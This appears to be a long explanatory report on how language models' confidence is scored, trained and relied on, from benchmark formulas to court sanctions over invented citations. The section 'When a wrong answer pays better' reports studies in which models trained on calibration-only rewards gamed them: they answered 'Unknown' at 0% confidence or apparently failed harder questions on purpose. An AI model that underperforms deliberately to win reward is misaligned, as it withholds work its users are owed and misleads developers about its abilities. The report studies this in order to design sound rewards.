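Gemini 4 Carbon may well be the better choice for some users. Its accuracy can't be much above 65%, or its net score would put it among the leaders. But it answers at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, against Fable's 12%. If Carbon's accuracy were 50%, it would answer about 2% wrongly, and the two models would score the same at an error penalty of 2.9. Carbon would then be better for users if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good, and Fable would be better otherwise.

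### What the Intelligence Index does with these figures

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index v5. AA-Omniscience has 15% of the weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. A model's contribution from this test, in index points, is:

10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

This formula has a side effect. Suppose that Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one more question in every hundred, one that it used to decline, and made no new errors. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%. But the same 12 wrong answers would now be out of 20 questions instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. The table compares this with other changes:

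| Correct | Wrong | Partial or none | Hallucination rate | Index points | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 10.04 | 67 |
| 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 10.00 | 68 |
| 80 | 11 | 9 | 55% | 10.25 | 69 |
| 79 | 11 | 10 | 52% | 10.28 | 68 |
| 88 | 12 | 0 | 100% | 8.80 | 76 |

Learning one more answer lowers the contribution slightly, from 10.04 to 10.00. Declining a question that the model used to get wrong (fourth row) earns more than getting it right (third row). In the last row, the model has learned the answers to all nine questions it used to miss without giving a wrong answer, but it loses 1.24 points.

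If u is the share of questions not answered correctly and h is the hallucination rate, raising accuracy by a small amount x adds 10x points. It also shrinks the denominator of the hallucination rate, which raises the rate by about xh/u and subtracts 5xh/u points. The model's score falls overall if h is greater than 2u. That threshold is 42% at 79% accuracy and 20% at 90% accuracy. Below 50% accuracy the score can't fall this way, because the hallucination rate would have to exceed 100%. No model at the 2025 launch had accuracy above 39%, so the problem arises only now that models are much more accurate.

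The same calculation shows how confident a model must be for answering to improve its expected contribution. For the same small change in the share of questions, replacing abstentions with right answers adds 10 − 5h/u, and replacing them with wrong answers subtracts 5/u. The error penalty is therefore L = 1/(2u − h). With Claude 4.1 Opus's figures from 2025, L is about 1.3 and the correctness threshold is about 56%. With GPT-5's figures, the threshold is about 71%. With Fable's, 2u − h is negative, so answering doesn't improve the expected contribution at any level of confidence.

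Dividing the wrong answers by all questions would fix this. A right answer would then always add 10 points per unit and a wrong one always subtract 5, giving a threshold of one third. Using the net score for the whole 15% would also work, with a threshold of 50%.

The side effect is small for a single answer, but the top two models were only one point apart when Artificial Analysis launched the index in October. The low weight on hallucination probably matters more. GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% gives it about 2 of the 5 available points, while Gemini 4 Argon's 4% gives it 4.8. Even if Astra matched Argon's rate without losing accuracy, it would gain less than three points. Argon was eight points behind the leader in October.

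AutomationBench-AA, another test in the index, also penalizes errors. It gives an agent credit for the share of a task's objectives it completes, but no credit if it violates a guardrail. Suppose an agent has completed 60% of the objectives, and continuing would lead it to either finish the rest or violate a guardrail. It should continue only if its chance of finishing is above 60%. Gemini 4 Argon led this test in October with 78%. It also has one of the two lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, but one model is not enough to show that the two results are related.

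### The Decision Index

Artificial Analysis does grade confidence directly in its Decision Index v2.1, which is mainly for a different kind of program. A decision model picks from a fixed set of options and gives a probability for each. Given a customer's message that payouts have been failing for three days and the rent is due tomorrow, it might choose which team should handle the message, whether it is urgent and how upset the customer is. Artificial Analysis scores each answer with the formula

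Decision Score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

where p is the probability of the chosen option and c is 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over many questions, this is 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score). A right answer scores between 50 and 100, and a wrong one between 50 and 0. A model that is right with 90% confidence scores 99.5, and one that is wrong with 90% confidence scores 9.5.

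Artificial Analysis explains the formula as the average net benefit, over every possible threshold, to a user who accepts answers above the threshold and sends the other questions elsewhere. It equals 100 times the average of Terven and colleagues' scoring rule over all thresholds, plus 50, so it shares that rule's advantages over the plain Brier score. An evaluator who uses it doesn't have to choose one error penalty for everyone.

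Five of the six tests in the index use the Decision Score. One adapts AA-Omniscience to fixed options, and another takes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and adds an option to decline. The largest, AA-Paperclip, requires 15 answers about each of 1,500 documents, such as resumes and invoices, and scores each document's answers as one decision. If all 15 must be right, a model that reported its confidence in a single answer as its confidence in the whole document would lose a lot of points, as with the 20-claim biography.

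The sixth test, AA-Symmetry, measures whether a model's confidence stays the same when a question is reworded or negated, or its options are reordered. A question scores zero if the model's preferred option changes. Otherwise, the score falls as the spread in that option's probability grows, after an adjustment for chance. With four options, a model that gives the same choice 90% in one version and 70% in another scores about 0.73. Chatbots might do poorly on this test, because Meyer and colleagues shifted stated confidence by four to eight points just by rewording the request.

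Artificial Analysis says it can measure these models' calibration because each of the fixed options has its own probability. The comparison can include ordinary language models, but a company that wants a chatbot to answer open questions would learn only a little from it. None of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index, which covers the models most people use, measures calibration.

### Forecasting contests

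Participants in forecasting contests submit probabilities as their answers. Metaculus, a website that runs contests for people and AI systems, asks for the chance that an event will happen by a certain date and applies a logarithmic score once the result is known. Its peer score compares a forecaster with the others on the same question. For a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, minus the average of the same quantity for everyone else.

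Suppose one system gives an event a 90% chance and everyone else gives it 70%. The system gains about 25 points if the event happens and loses about 110 if it doesn't. On average, the 90% forecast gains about 12 points when the true chance is 90% and loses about 15 when it is 70%. To win over many questions, a system therefore has to use information that the others lack and weight it correctly, rather than just state higher confidence.

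Forecasting also avoids the problem of leaked answers that affects exams, since nobody knows the result when the system answers. But results can take months to arrive, and systems tend to get related questions right or wrong together, so a contest with hundreds of questions may provide much less evidence than that number suggests. A good forecaster also isn't necessarily a well-calibrated chatbot. Contest systems often combine several runs and adjust the final probability, while someone asking a chatbot for a person's birthday gets a single reply, usually without a percentage.

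### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't mention calibration. A provider could declare a calibration error or a Brier score, but the wording doesn't require it.

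Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Calibrated confidence scores would help them decide when to check an answer, but the article leaves the provider to choose how to meet the requirement.

General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, come under separate rules. Developers of the most powerful ones must document their evaluation results, criteria and metrics for regulators, but the Act doesn't require them to measure calibration. Technical standards could still cover it, because Article 15 also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Until they do, the maker of a hiring system that is right 90% of the time but always reports 99% confidence could apparently meet the duty to declare accuracy by stating the 90%.

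## What training on these metrics does to calibration

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and each stage improves a different score. Pretraining lowers the next-word loss. Preference training raises the ratings its answers get from people, or from a model that imitates people's choices. Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers raises the share the chatbot answers correctly. Of these scores, only the next-word loss directly rewards accurate probabilities.

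### What next-word loss teaches

Next-word loss is the average logarithm from which perplexity is computed. If a model gives too much probability to the texts it rates as likely, it can lower this loss by scaling that probability down. Kalai and colleagues show that the size of the excess equals the rate at which the loss would change if the model began to rescale. At a minimum of the loss, this rate is zero, so there is no excess.

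This is a weak kind of calibration because it compares only two totals. A model that gave every text the same probability would meet this standard. But it is enough to prove that a pretrained model will produce falsehoods, even if its training text contains none.

Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how likely the next item is to be new. By this estimate, about 20% of further birthday mentions would concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. The model supplies a date anyway and is wrong 364 times out of 365, so its hallucination rate, the share of birthday prompts it completes with a false date, is about 20%.

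The theorem extends this to any model and any training method. The proof uses the language model as a classifier, which labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier on a test where half the texts are valid. Nothing in the training data distinguishes an unseen person's true birthday from the false ones, so the classifier is wrong about half the time on the unseen 20%. This adds 10 percentage points to the classifier's error rate, and doubling that gives an error rate of 20% when the model writes.

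With the smaller terms included, the bound for birthdays holds with at least 99% probability and reads

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, N is the number of training examples and δ is the miscalibration. If s is 20% and δ is zero, 100 million examples guarantee a rate of at least 18%. One million examples guarantee only about 8%, because the third term is much larger.

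In a supplement, Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that hallucinates almost as rarely as the bound allows. It memorizes every date it has seen, declines to answer as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks a random date for anyone unfamiliar. So calibration alone doesn't force a model to hallucinate much more often than s.

The bound covers only arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. It does not predict errors on country capitals, which appear many times in training text and which models rarely get wrong. Models have also invented many book and article references, even though most real references appear more than once in training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be poor at storing lists of references.

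### Calibrated without knowing when to abstain

The model that picks random dates assigns each date a probability of 1/365 and is right one time in 365, so its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But it still gives a date when it should decline to answer.

In a 2025 example from OpenAI, researchers asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. No single reply indicated that the model didn't know.

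A model can also be poorly calibrated without hallucinating. A model that answers "I don't know" to every birthday question never hallucinates, but if the training text answers 90% of such questions, the model's probabilities are off by 90 percentage points, and δ is large enough to cancel the bound. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model should be poorly calibrated in this sense once later training has taught it not to hallucinate. A loss of calibration after pretraining is therefore not always a fault. Users need the confidence a model expresses, or its decision to answer at all, to match how often it is right.

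### Testing the bound

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory on models small enough to train thousands of them. PNAS published the paper in February 2026. Its reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original bound.

The simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 true film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 statements. Miao and Kearns varied how often the facts recurred in the training data. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

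For a calibrated model, the bound at the far end would be close to 100%. These models were miscalibrated, which lowers the bound, and their miscalibration grew with the share of facts seen once. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the relationship better than its exact size. Miao and Kearns accept this and treat the inequality as a guide.

The researchers then deliberately worsened calibration by counting about 6% of the training examples one extra time, which cut hallucination by half in some cases. The repetition makes a model overconfident about those facts, so it draws on them more often and produces fewer uncertain combinations.

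The same technique had mixed results on neural networks trained on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut the hallucination rate of T5-small by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to current chatbots, repeating examples late in training raised the rate, and only early repetition lowered it, by 8% to 10%. All of these networks date from 2020 or earlier, so it's hard to say how repetition would affect a modern model.

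### Preference training

The best-known evidence on how post-training affects calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On part of the MMLU exam, the pretrained model's probabilities for the answer letters had an expected calibration error of 0.007, which rose to 0.074 after post-training. Kalai and colleagues cite the report as evidence that pretrained models are calibrated, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that later training often makes calibration worse. However, GPT-4 is long out of date, and the plots concern letter probabilities that a chatbot's users never see.

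The reward model, which scores answers during preference training, may be part of the explanation. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) reported that reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, whatever their quality. A language model can then raise its reward by writing "95% sure" more often, without getting any more answers right. The paper's remedies included adding stated confidence to the reward model's training, as Damani and colleagues note. The bias resembles that of the LLM judges that rejected hedged correct answers. However, the ratings in VLFeedback favored hedged descriptions of images, so the bias does not always favor confidence.

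In November 2026, Moon compared the four small open models from the threshold test after supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, and again after preference tuning. Moon gave both versions of each model 500 multiple-choice questions and measured overconfidence as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy. Overconfidence rose after preference tuning in all four models, by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy changed by only half a point.

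The increase looks like sharpening, which raises the leading option's probability without changing the order of the options. Suppose a model gives four options 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Squaring these and rescaling them to total 100% gives the first option 94%. Taking square roots and rescaling restores the original figures. A correction called temperature scaling works this way, with its strength fitted to questions with known answers. After Moon applied it, the two stages differed by at most 0.015 in calibration error and 0.016 in AUROC, so preference tuning had exaggerated the confidence without destroying the information in it. Kadavath and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that adjusting a single temperature largely repaired the calibration of a preference-trained model.

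A developer can easily make this repair, but someone who reads only the chatbot's text can't. The four models are also weaker evidence than they seem, because their preference data came from only two lineages. The overconfidence didn't carry over into every decision. When Moon told the models to abstain below 75% confidence, all four scored better after preference tuning than before it.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards ignore confidence

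The usual reward for training reasoning models is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, so it favors guessing just as accuracy scores do. If the model also states a confidence, the reward is the same whether it states 5% or 100%, so training does not directly correct the stated confidence.

Damani and colleagues compared this reward with one that grades confidence as well:

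reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The subtracted term is the Brier penalty. A right answer at 100% confidence scores 1, a wrong one at 100% scores −1, and a wrong one at 0% scores 0.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed from two thirds of the questions, so it often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and science.

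| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

In the second row, the ECE on HotpotQA equals the error rate of 37% and the AUROC is at chance, as expected from a model that states almost 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error fell below the pretrained model's only because it got more answers right. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which again equals the model's error rate.

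The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward still had information about which answers were doubtful. The probabilities it gave to the words of its HotpotQA answers had an AUROC of 0.72, so they separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the stated confidence in the third row did. Training had given the model no incentive to put this information into the percentage.

The Brier penalty lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward, though some came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a percentage. Writing the analysis lowered the ECE of the model trained with the ordinary reward from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an ECE of 0.09 even without it.

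### When a wrong answer pays better

This reward needs its correctness term to discourage deliberately wrong answers. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence. The expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), so the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer. Without the correctness term, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is zero when p is either 0 or 1. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, then loses 0.24 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence loses nothing.

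Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that training can exploit this. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several rewards. The table gives its accuracy on questions of medium difficulty from two mathematics collections and a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA, modified |
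|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 75.5% | 39.4% | 42.5% |
| Brier score only | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Log score only | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness + Brier score | 74.8% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier score | 75.2% | 0.01% | 23.2% |
| Correctness + log score | 69.8% | 0% | 6.2% |

When trained with a plain Brier or log reward, the model answered almost no questions correctly in any dataset. It could reply "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which was accurate because the grader marked that reply as wrong. Ordinary training had produced a model very close to the always-wrong, perfectly calibrated one that Kalai and colleagues imagined.

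Adding a reward for correctness didn't always prevent the collapse, as the last two rows show. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward for an honest answer with probability p of being correct is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model gets more reward by failing those questions on purpose. With the log score, the break-even point is about 65%. On the modified HotpotQA, the double penalty cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones, which suggests that the model was selectively failing the harder questions.

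Tan and colleagues prove that a safe reward must be a proper scoring rule and must never give a right answer less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. The reward used by Damani and colleagues only just meets the second condition, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at 0% confidence. With the double penalty, it fails that condition, because a right answer at 0% confidence loses a point while a wrong one still earns 0. A log score can also work if its weight is small enough and the stated confidence can't get too close to 0% or 100%.

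Some safe rewards penalize overconfidence more than equal underconfidence, and others do the opposite. Models trained with them mostly erred in the expected direction, so a developer who considers overconfidence the greater danger could choose a reward accordingly. But a sound incentive doesn't guarantee that training will go well. One reward that met both conditions and favored underconfidence reached only 22.6% on the medium DeepMath questions, compared with 39.4% for rewarding correctness alone.

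### How far the training carries over

Training with the Brier penalty instead of the ordinary reward cut calibration error by more than half on the six datasets that Damani and colleagues did not train on, but the resulting ECE of 0.21 is still high. When they trained on mathematics instead, the ECE on other subjects was 0.25 with the Brier penalty and 0.49 with the ordinary reward. A short round of supervised training beforehand lowered the 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell to 43.8%, four percentage points below the pretrained model's.

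A separate program that estimates whether each answer is right can partly replace the calibration reward. Damani and colleagues trained one on answers from the model with the ordinary reward. On HotpotQA, its ECE of 0.07 and AUROC of 0.66 nearly matched the results of the calibration reward. On the other sets, its ECE of 0.24 was also close, but its AUROC was only 0.58, against 0.68 for the calibration reward. The calibration reward's advantage on new subjects was therefore mostly in telling right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging because the study of scientific evidence found that this ability did not carry over to new subjects, although calibration did. Yax and colleagues likewise found that, on unfamiliar topics, confidence trained on familiar ones followed consistency more than accuracy.

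Moon had less success training OLMo 3 7B to state better confidence percentages, using supervised examples instead of a reward. In two of three runs, the model learned to state 29% for about 99% of its answers, which improved its Brier score but made the percentages nearly useless for choosing between answers. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different percentages.

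Moon also trained OLMo 3 to abstain according to a threshold in the prompt, using examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which was not in the training examples, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at a 75% threshold from 1% to more than 93%. After training, abstention depended more on the wording of the prompt than on the model's chance of being right.

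Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically solve this. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with a scheme that rewarded correct answers, penalized errors and didn't penalize abstaining. They tried four versions and found no consistent gains from the changes, though each run used only 504 questions. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues in which a model allowed to abstain ended up abstaining on everything.

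Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Damani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all successful training of reasoning models used right-or-wrong rewards, but that was before the leading models of December 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google now use a calibration reward. Launch tables omit calibration figures, but a company could train for calibration without publishing a score. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that Google trains its models to decline when they are unsure. A penalty for wrong answers might be enough to teach that, without a reward for stating confidence as an accurate percentage.

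## What misplaced confidence costs in use

A company that uses a chatbot to answer customers has to decide which answers to send without human review. If it bases that decision on the model's confidence, calibration errors cost it money.

### What a wrong "90%" costs

Suppose a firm uses a language model to answer 1,000 customer questions a day. The firm sends every answer with at least 90% confidence straight to the customer and has staff check the rest. A check costs $5 and always corrects an error. An error that reaches a customer costs $30 in refunds and lost business. The model gives 600 answers at 90% confidence and 400 at 60%.

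If answers marked "90%" are right 90% of the time, then 60 of the 600 unchecked answers are wrong, and those errors cost $1,800. Checking the other 400 costs $2,000, for a total of $3,800. Checking all 1,000 answers would cost $5,000, so using the model's confidence saves the firm $1,200 a day.

If answers given with 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time, then 150 of the unchecked answers are wrong. These errors cost $4,500 and bring the total to $6,500. The firm would have saved $1,500 by ignoring the model's confidence and checking every answer.

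An underconfident model instead wastes money on unnecessary checks. Suppose the 600 answers are right 90% of the time but the model assigns them only 75% confidence. No answer reaches the firm's cutoff, so staff check all 1,000. They find nothing wrong in 540 of the 600 extra checks.

| Model | Stated confidence in the 600 answers | Share of them right | Errors sent | Checks | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
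| Calibrated | 90% | 90% | 60 | 400 | $3,800 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 75% | 150 | 400 | $6,500 |
| Underconfident | 75% | 90% | 0 | 1,000 | $5,000 |

Sending an answer unchecked costs (1 − p) × $30 on average, where p is the probability that it is right. This is cheaper than a $5 check when p is above 1 − 5/30, or about 83%. This cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two prices, as does the correctness threshold for abstaining. The firm's 90% rule is about seven points above the cutoff. Meyer and colleagues shifted stated confidence by four to eight points just by rewording the request, so a small edit to the firm's prompt could use up that margin.

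At these prices, overconfidence is worse than underconfidence. A needless check wastes at most $5, while leaving a wrong answer unchecked costs $25 more than checking it. Underconfidence would be worse if a check took an expert an hour and errors did little harm.

The $2,700 difference between the calibrated and overconfident models comes partly from overconfidence and partly from the overconfident model's lower accuracy. If its stated confidence had been 75%, the firm would have checked everything and paid $5,000. Lower accuracy therefore accounts for $1,200 of the difference, and the firm's belief in the false 90% figure accounts for the other $1,500. Reports of real incidents rarely contain enough information to separate the two effects.

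Even a well-calibrated model may leave staff with a lot of work. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and is poor at discriminating between right and wrong ones. Withholding enough doubtful answers to bring its error rate down to 5% would also withhold more than half of its right answers. Staff would then have to check more than 60 of every 100 answers to catch about 23 errors.

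### What readers infer from the text

Chatbots seldom show users a confidence percentage, so users have to judge an answer from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this. The researchers gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and, in most cases, its explanation. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's own confidence, which the researchers took from its word probabilities.

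The table compares how well the models' confidence and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The readers saw the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model | Questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.746 | 0.602 |
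| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached readers. Readers' estimates were also much worse calibrated than the models' confidence. On the exam questions, this was mainly because readers gave high estimates to answers that were often wrong.

The choice of questions may exaggerate that overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a chatbot's performance on easier questions would expect higher accuracy. But the choice of questions can't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, which should be easier when the questions vary widely in difficulty.

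In a second experiment, the researchers used explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also used three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34, while the third gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

Readers responded strongly to the wording and trusted "I am not sure" least. They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text didn't help them find errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the statement of confidence. Longer answers also get more votes on Arena.

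Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched, such as "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. Calibration and discrimination both improved for all three models. This was a simulation, since no participant used a model that always worded its answers this way. The result depended little on where the researchers drew the lines between low, medium and high confidence.

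The participants' own answers did not improve. After seeing the model's answer to an exam question, they chose the same option 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence let them see which answers to doubt, but most of them didn't know the subject well enough to find a better one. Likewise, the firm's $5 check is worth paying for only if the checker knows the subject or can look it up.

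### Whether hedges help people or only put them off

Hedges improved people's accuracy in at least one experiment. In 2024, Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects. Distrust can probably improve a decision only when the person has another source or a plausible alternative.

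Small differences in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with each of several dozen phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
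| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between 88% and 96% could come from two people. The drop to almost zero is too large to explain that way, and it is a problem because "I'm not sure" was the most common hedge that the chat models in the study produced. *Wrong with Confidence* tested unprompted hedging and found that hedged answers were still right 36% of the time. People who relied on only 4% of such answers would reject most of the right ones along with the wrong ones, even though an answer with a 36% chance of being right might be a good place to start looking.

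More detailed signals of uncertainty don't necessarily work better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on decisions made with a model's help that marked uncertainty at three levels, on individual words, on the relationships an answer asserted, and on the answer as a whole. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at finding its errors. Marking relationships made people less likely to click links or search the web, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. Marking relationships or whole answers lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

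According to research reviewed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when they barely support the answer. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) says that people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are fabricated, and that people short of time often trust an answer instead of checking it.

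### Invented cases in court

Lawyers depend on references more than most people do, and court records often show what happened when they didn't check them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a filing. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, records that they cited at least six cases that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

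Asking the same model for the full opinions was not an independent check, because the model could invent a whole opinion as easily as a citation. Castel sanctioned the lawyers for more than the original mistake. He found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they kept defending the cases instead of promptly correcting the record. It is hard to know whether a hedge from ChatGPT would have stopped them, since they ignored a warning from the court.

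In 2025, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was only alleged. By November 23, 2026, it contained 2,334 decisions, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The figure of 1,598 cases for June 2026 is a worldwide total and not an American one. American Legal Blogger gives it for June 9 and adds that 496 of the cases involved licensed attorneys. At the start of that month the database had 1,058 US cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The US count reached 1,240 by July 27, when Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, broke it down by year:

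| Year | US cases | With monetary sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | not given |
| 2024 | 37 | not given |
| 2025 | 524 | 97 |
| 2026, to July 27 | 668 | 58 |

Most of the people responsible in 2026 were representing themselves, but 256 of the cases involved lawyers, already more than the 208 in all of 2025. These lawyers had a professional duty to check their citations, and the *Mata* ruling was well known by then. Telling people to check is evidently not enough. At the firm, if staff approved a quarter of their 400 answers without reading them, 40 more errors would reach customers and cost $1,200 a day, even with a perfectly calibrated model.

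People may rely on AI without having set out to use a chatbot. In 2026, a senior prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. According to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the reference apparently came from an AI response to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

### What the errors cost, and who pays

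AI-related monetary sanctions in the US most often fall between $1,000 and $5,000, but some are far larger. ComplexDiscovery reports at least $145,000 in the first quarter of 2026, nearly all of it from a $109,700 matter in Oregon and a $30,000 fine from a federal appeals court. Opponents bear costs too, because they have to look for cases that don't exist. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which the court ordered an attorney to pay the other side more than $55,000 for the time it spent on AI fabrications.

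Checking whether a cited case exists costs far less than citing a fake one. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that finds the case a citation points to. If a check takes $10 of a lawyer's time and a fake citation costs $5,000, skipping the check makes sense only above 99.8% confidence that the case exists. A lawyer who follows this rule should check practically every citation, and better calibration would hardly change that.

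Better calibration would help more with errors that are hard to find. Hicks cites tests of AI-written briefs in which the best models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on real decisions that a court had since set aside. A lawyer has to know the case well to notice an unnecessary concession, so accurately flagging doubtful paragraphs could save hours.

### What the court counts leave out

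Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a similar list for the United Kingdom, calls the problem still significant and says he had expected better technology to have largely solved it by now. Both may be right about their own data, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have written with AI. Without that total, no one can calculate what share contained an invented case.

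Lawyers must be preparing many filings with AI help. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year before. The lists also miss an unknown number of errors because, as UNC Law Library points out, they contain only the cases where someone got caught and the court reported it. The same article cites 2025 research in which legal research tools that look up real documents still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of test questions. If lawyers' everyday questions produce errors at anything like that rate, either lawyers catch most of them before filing or nobody notices them.

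Lee's list also has the opposite problem, because it includes suspected and disputed cases. Lee warns that being on the list doesn't establish that anyone used AI.

Without a denominator, it is also hard to say who is most at risk. Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford Law School, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or small firms. These firms may have fewer people to check a draft, but they are also common, so the figure doesn't show that their lawyers make more such errors per filing.

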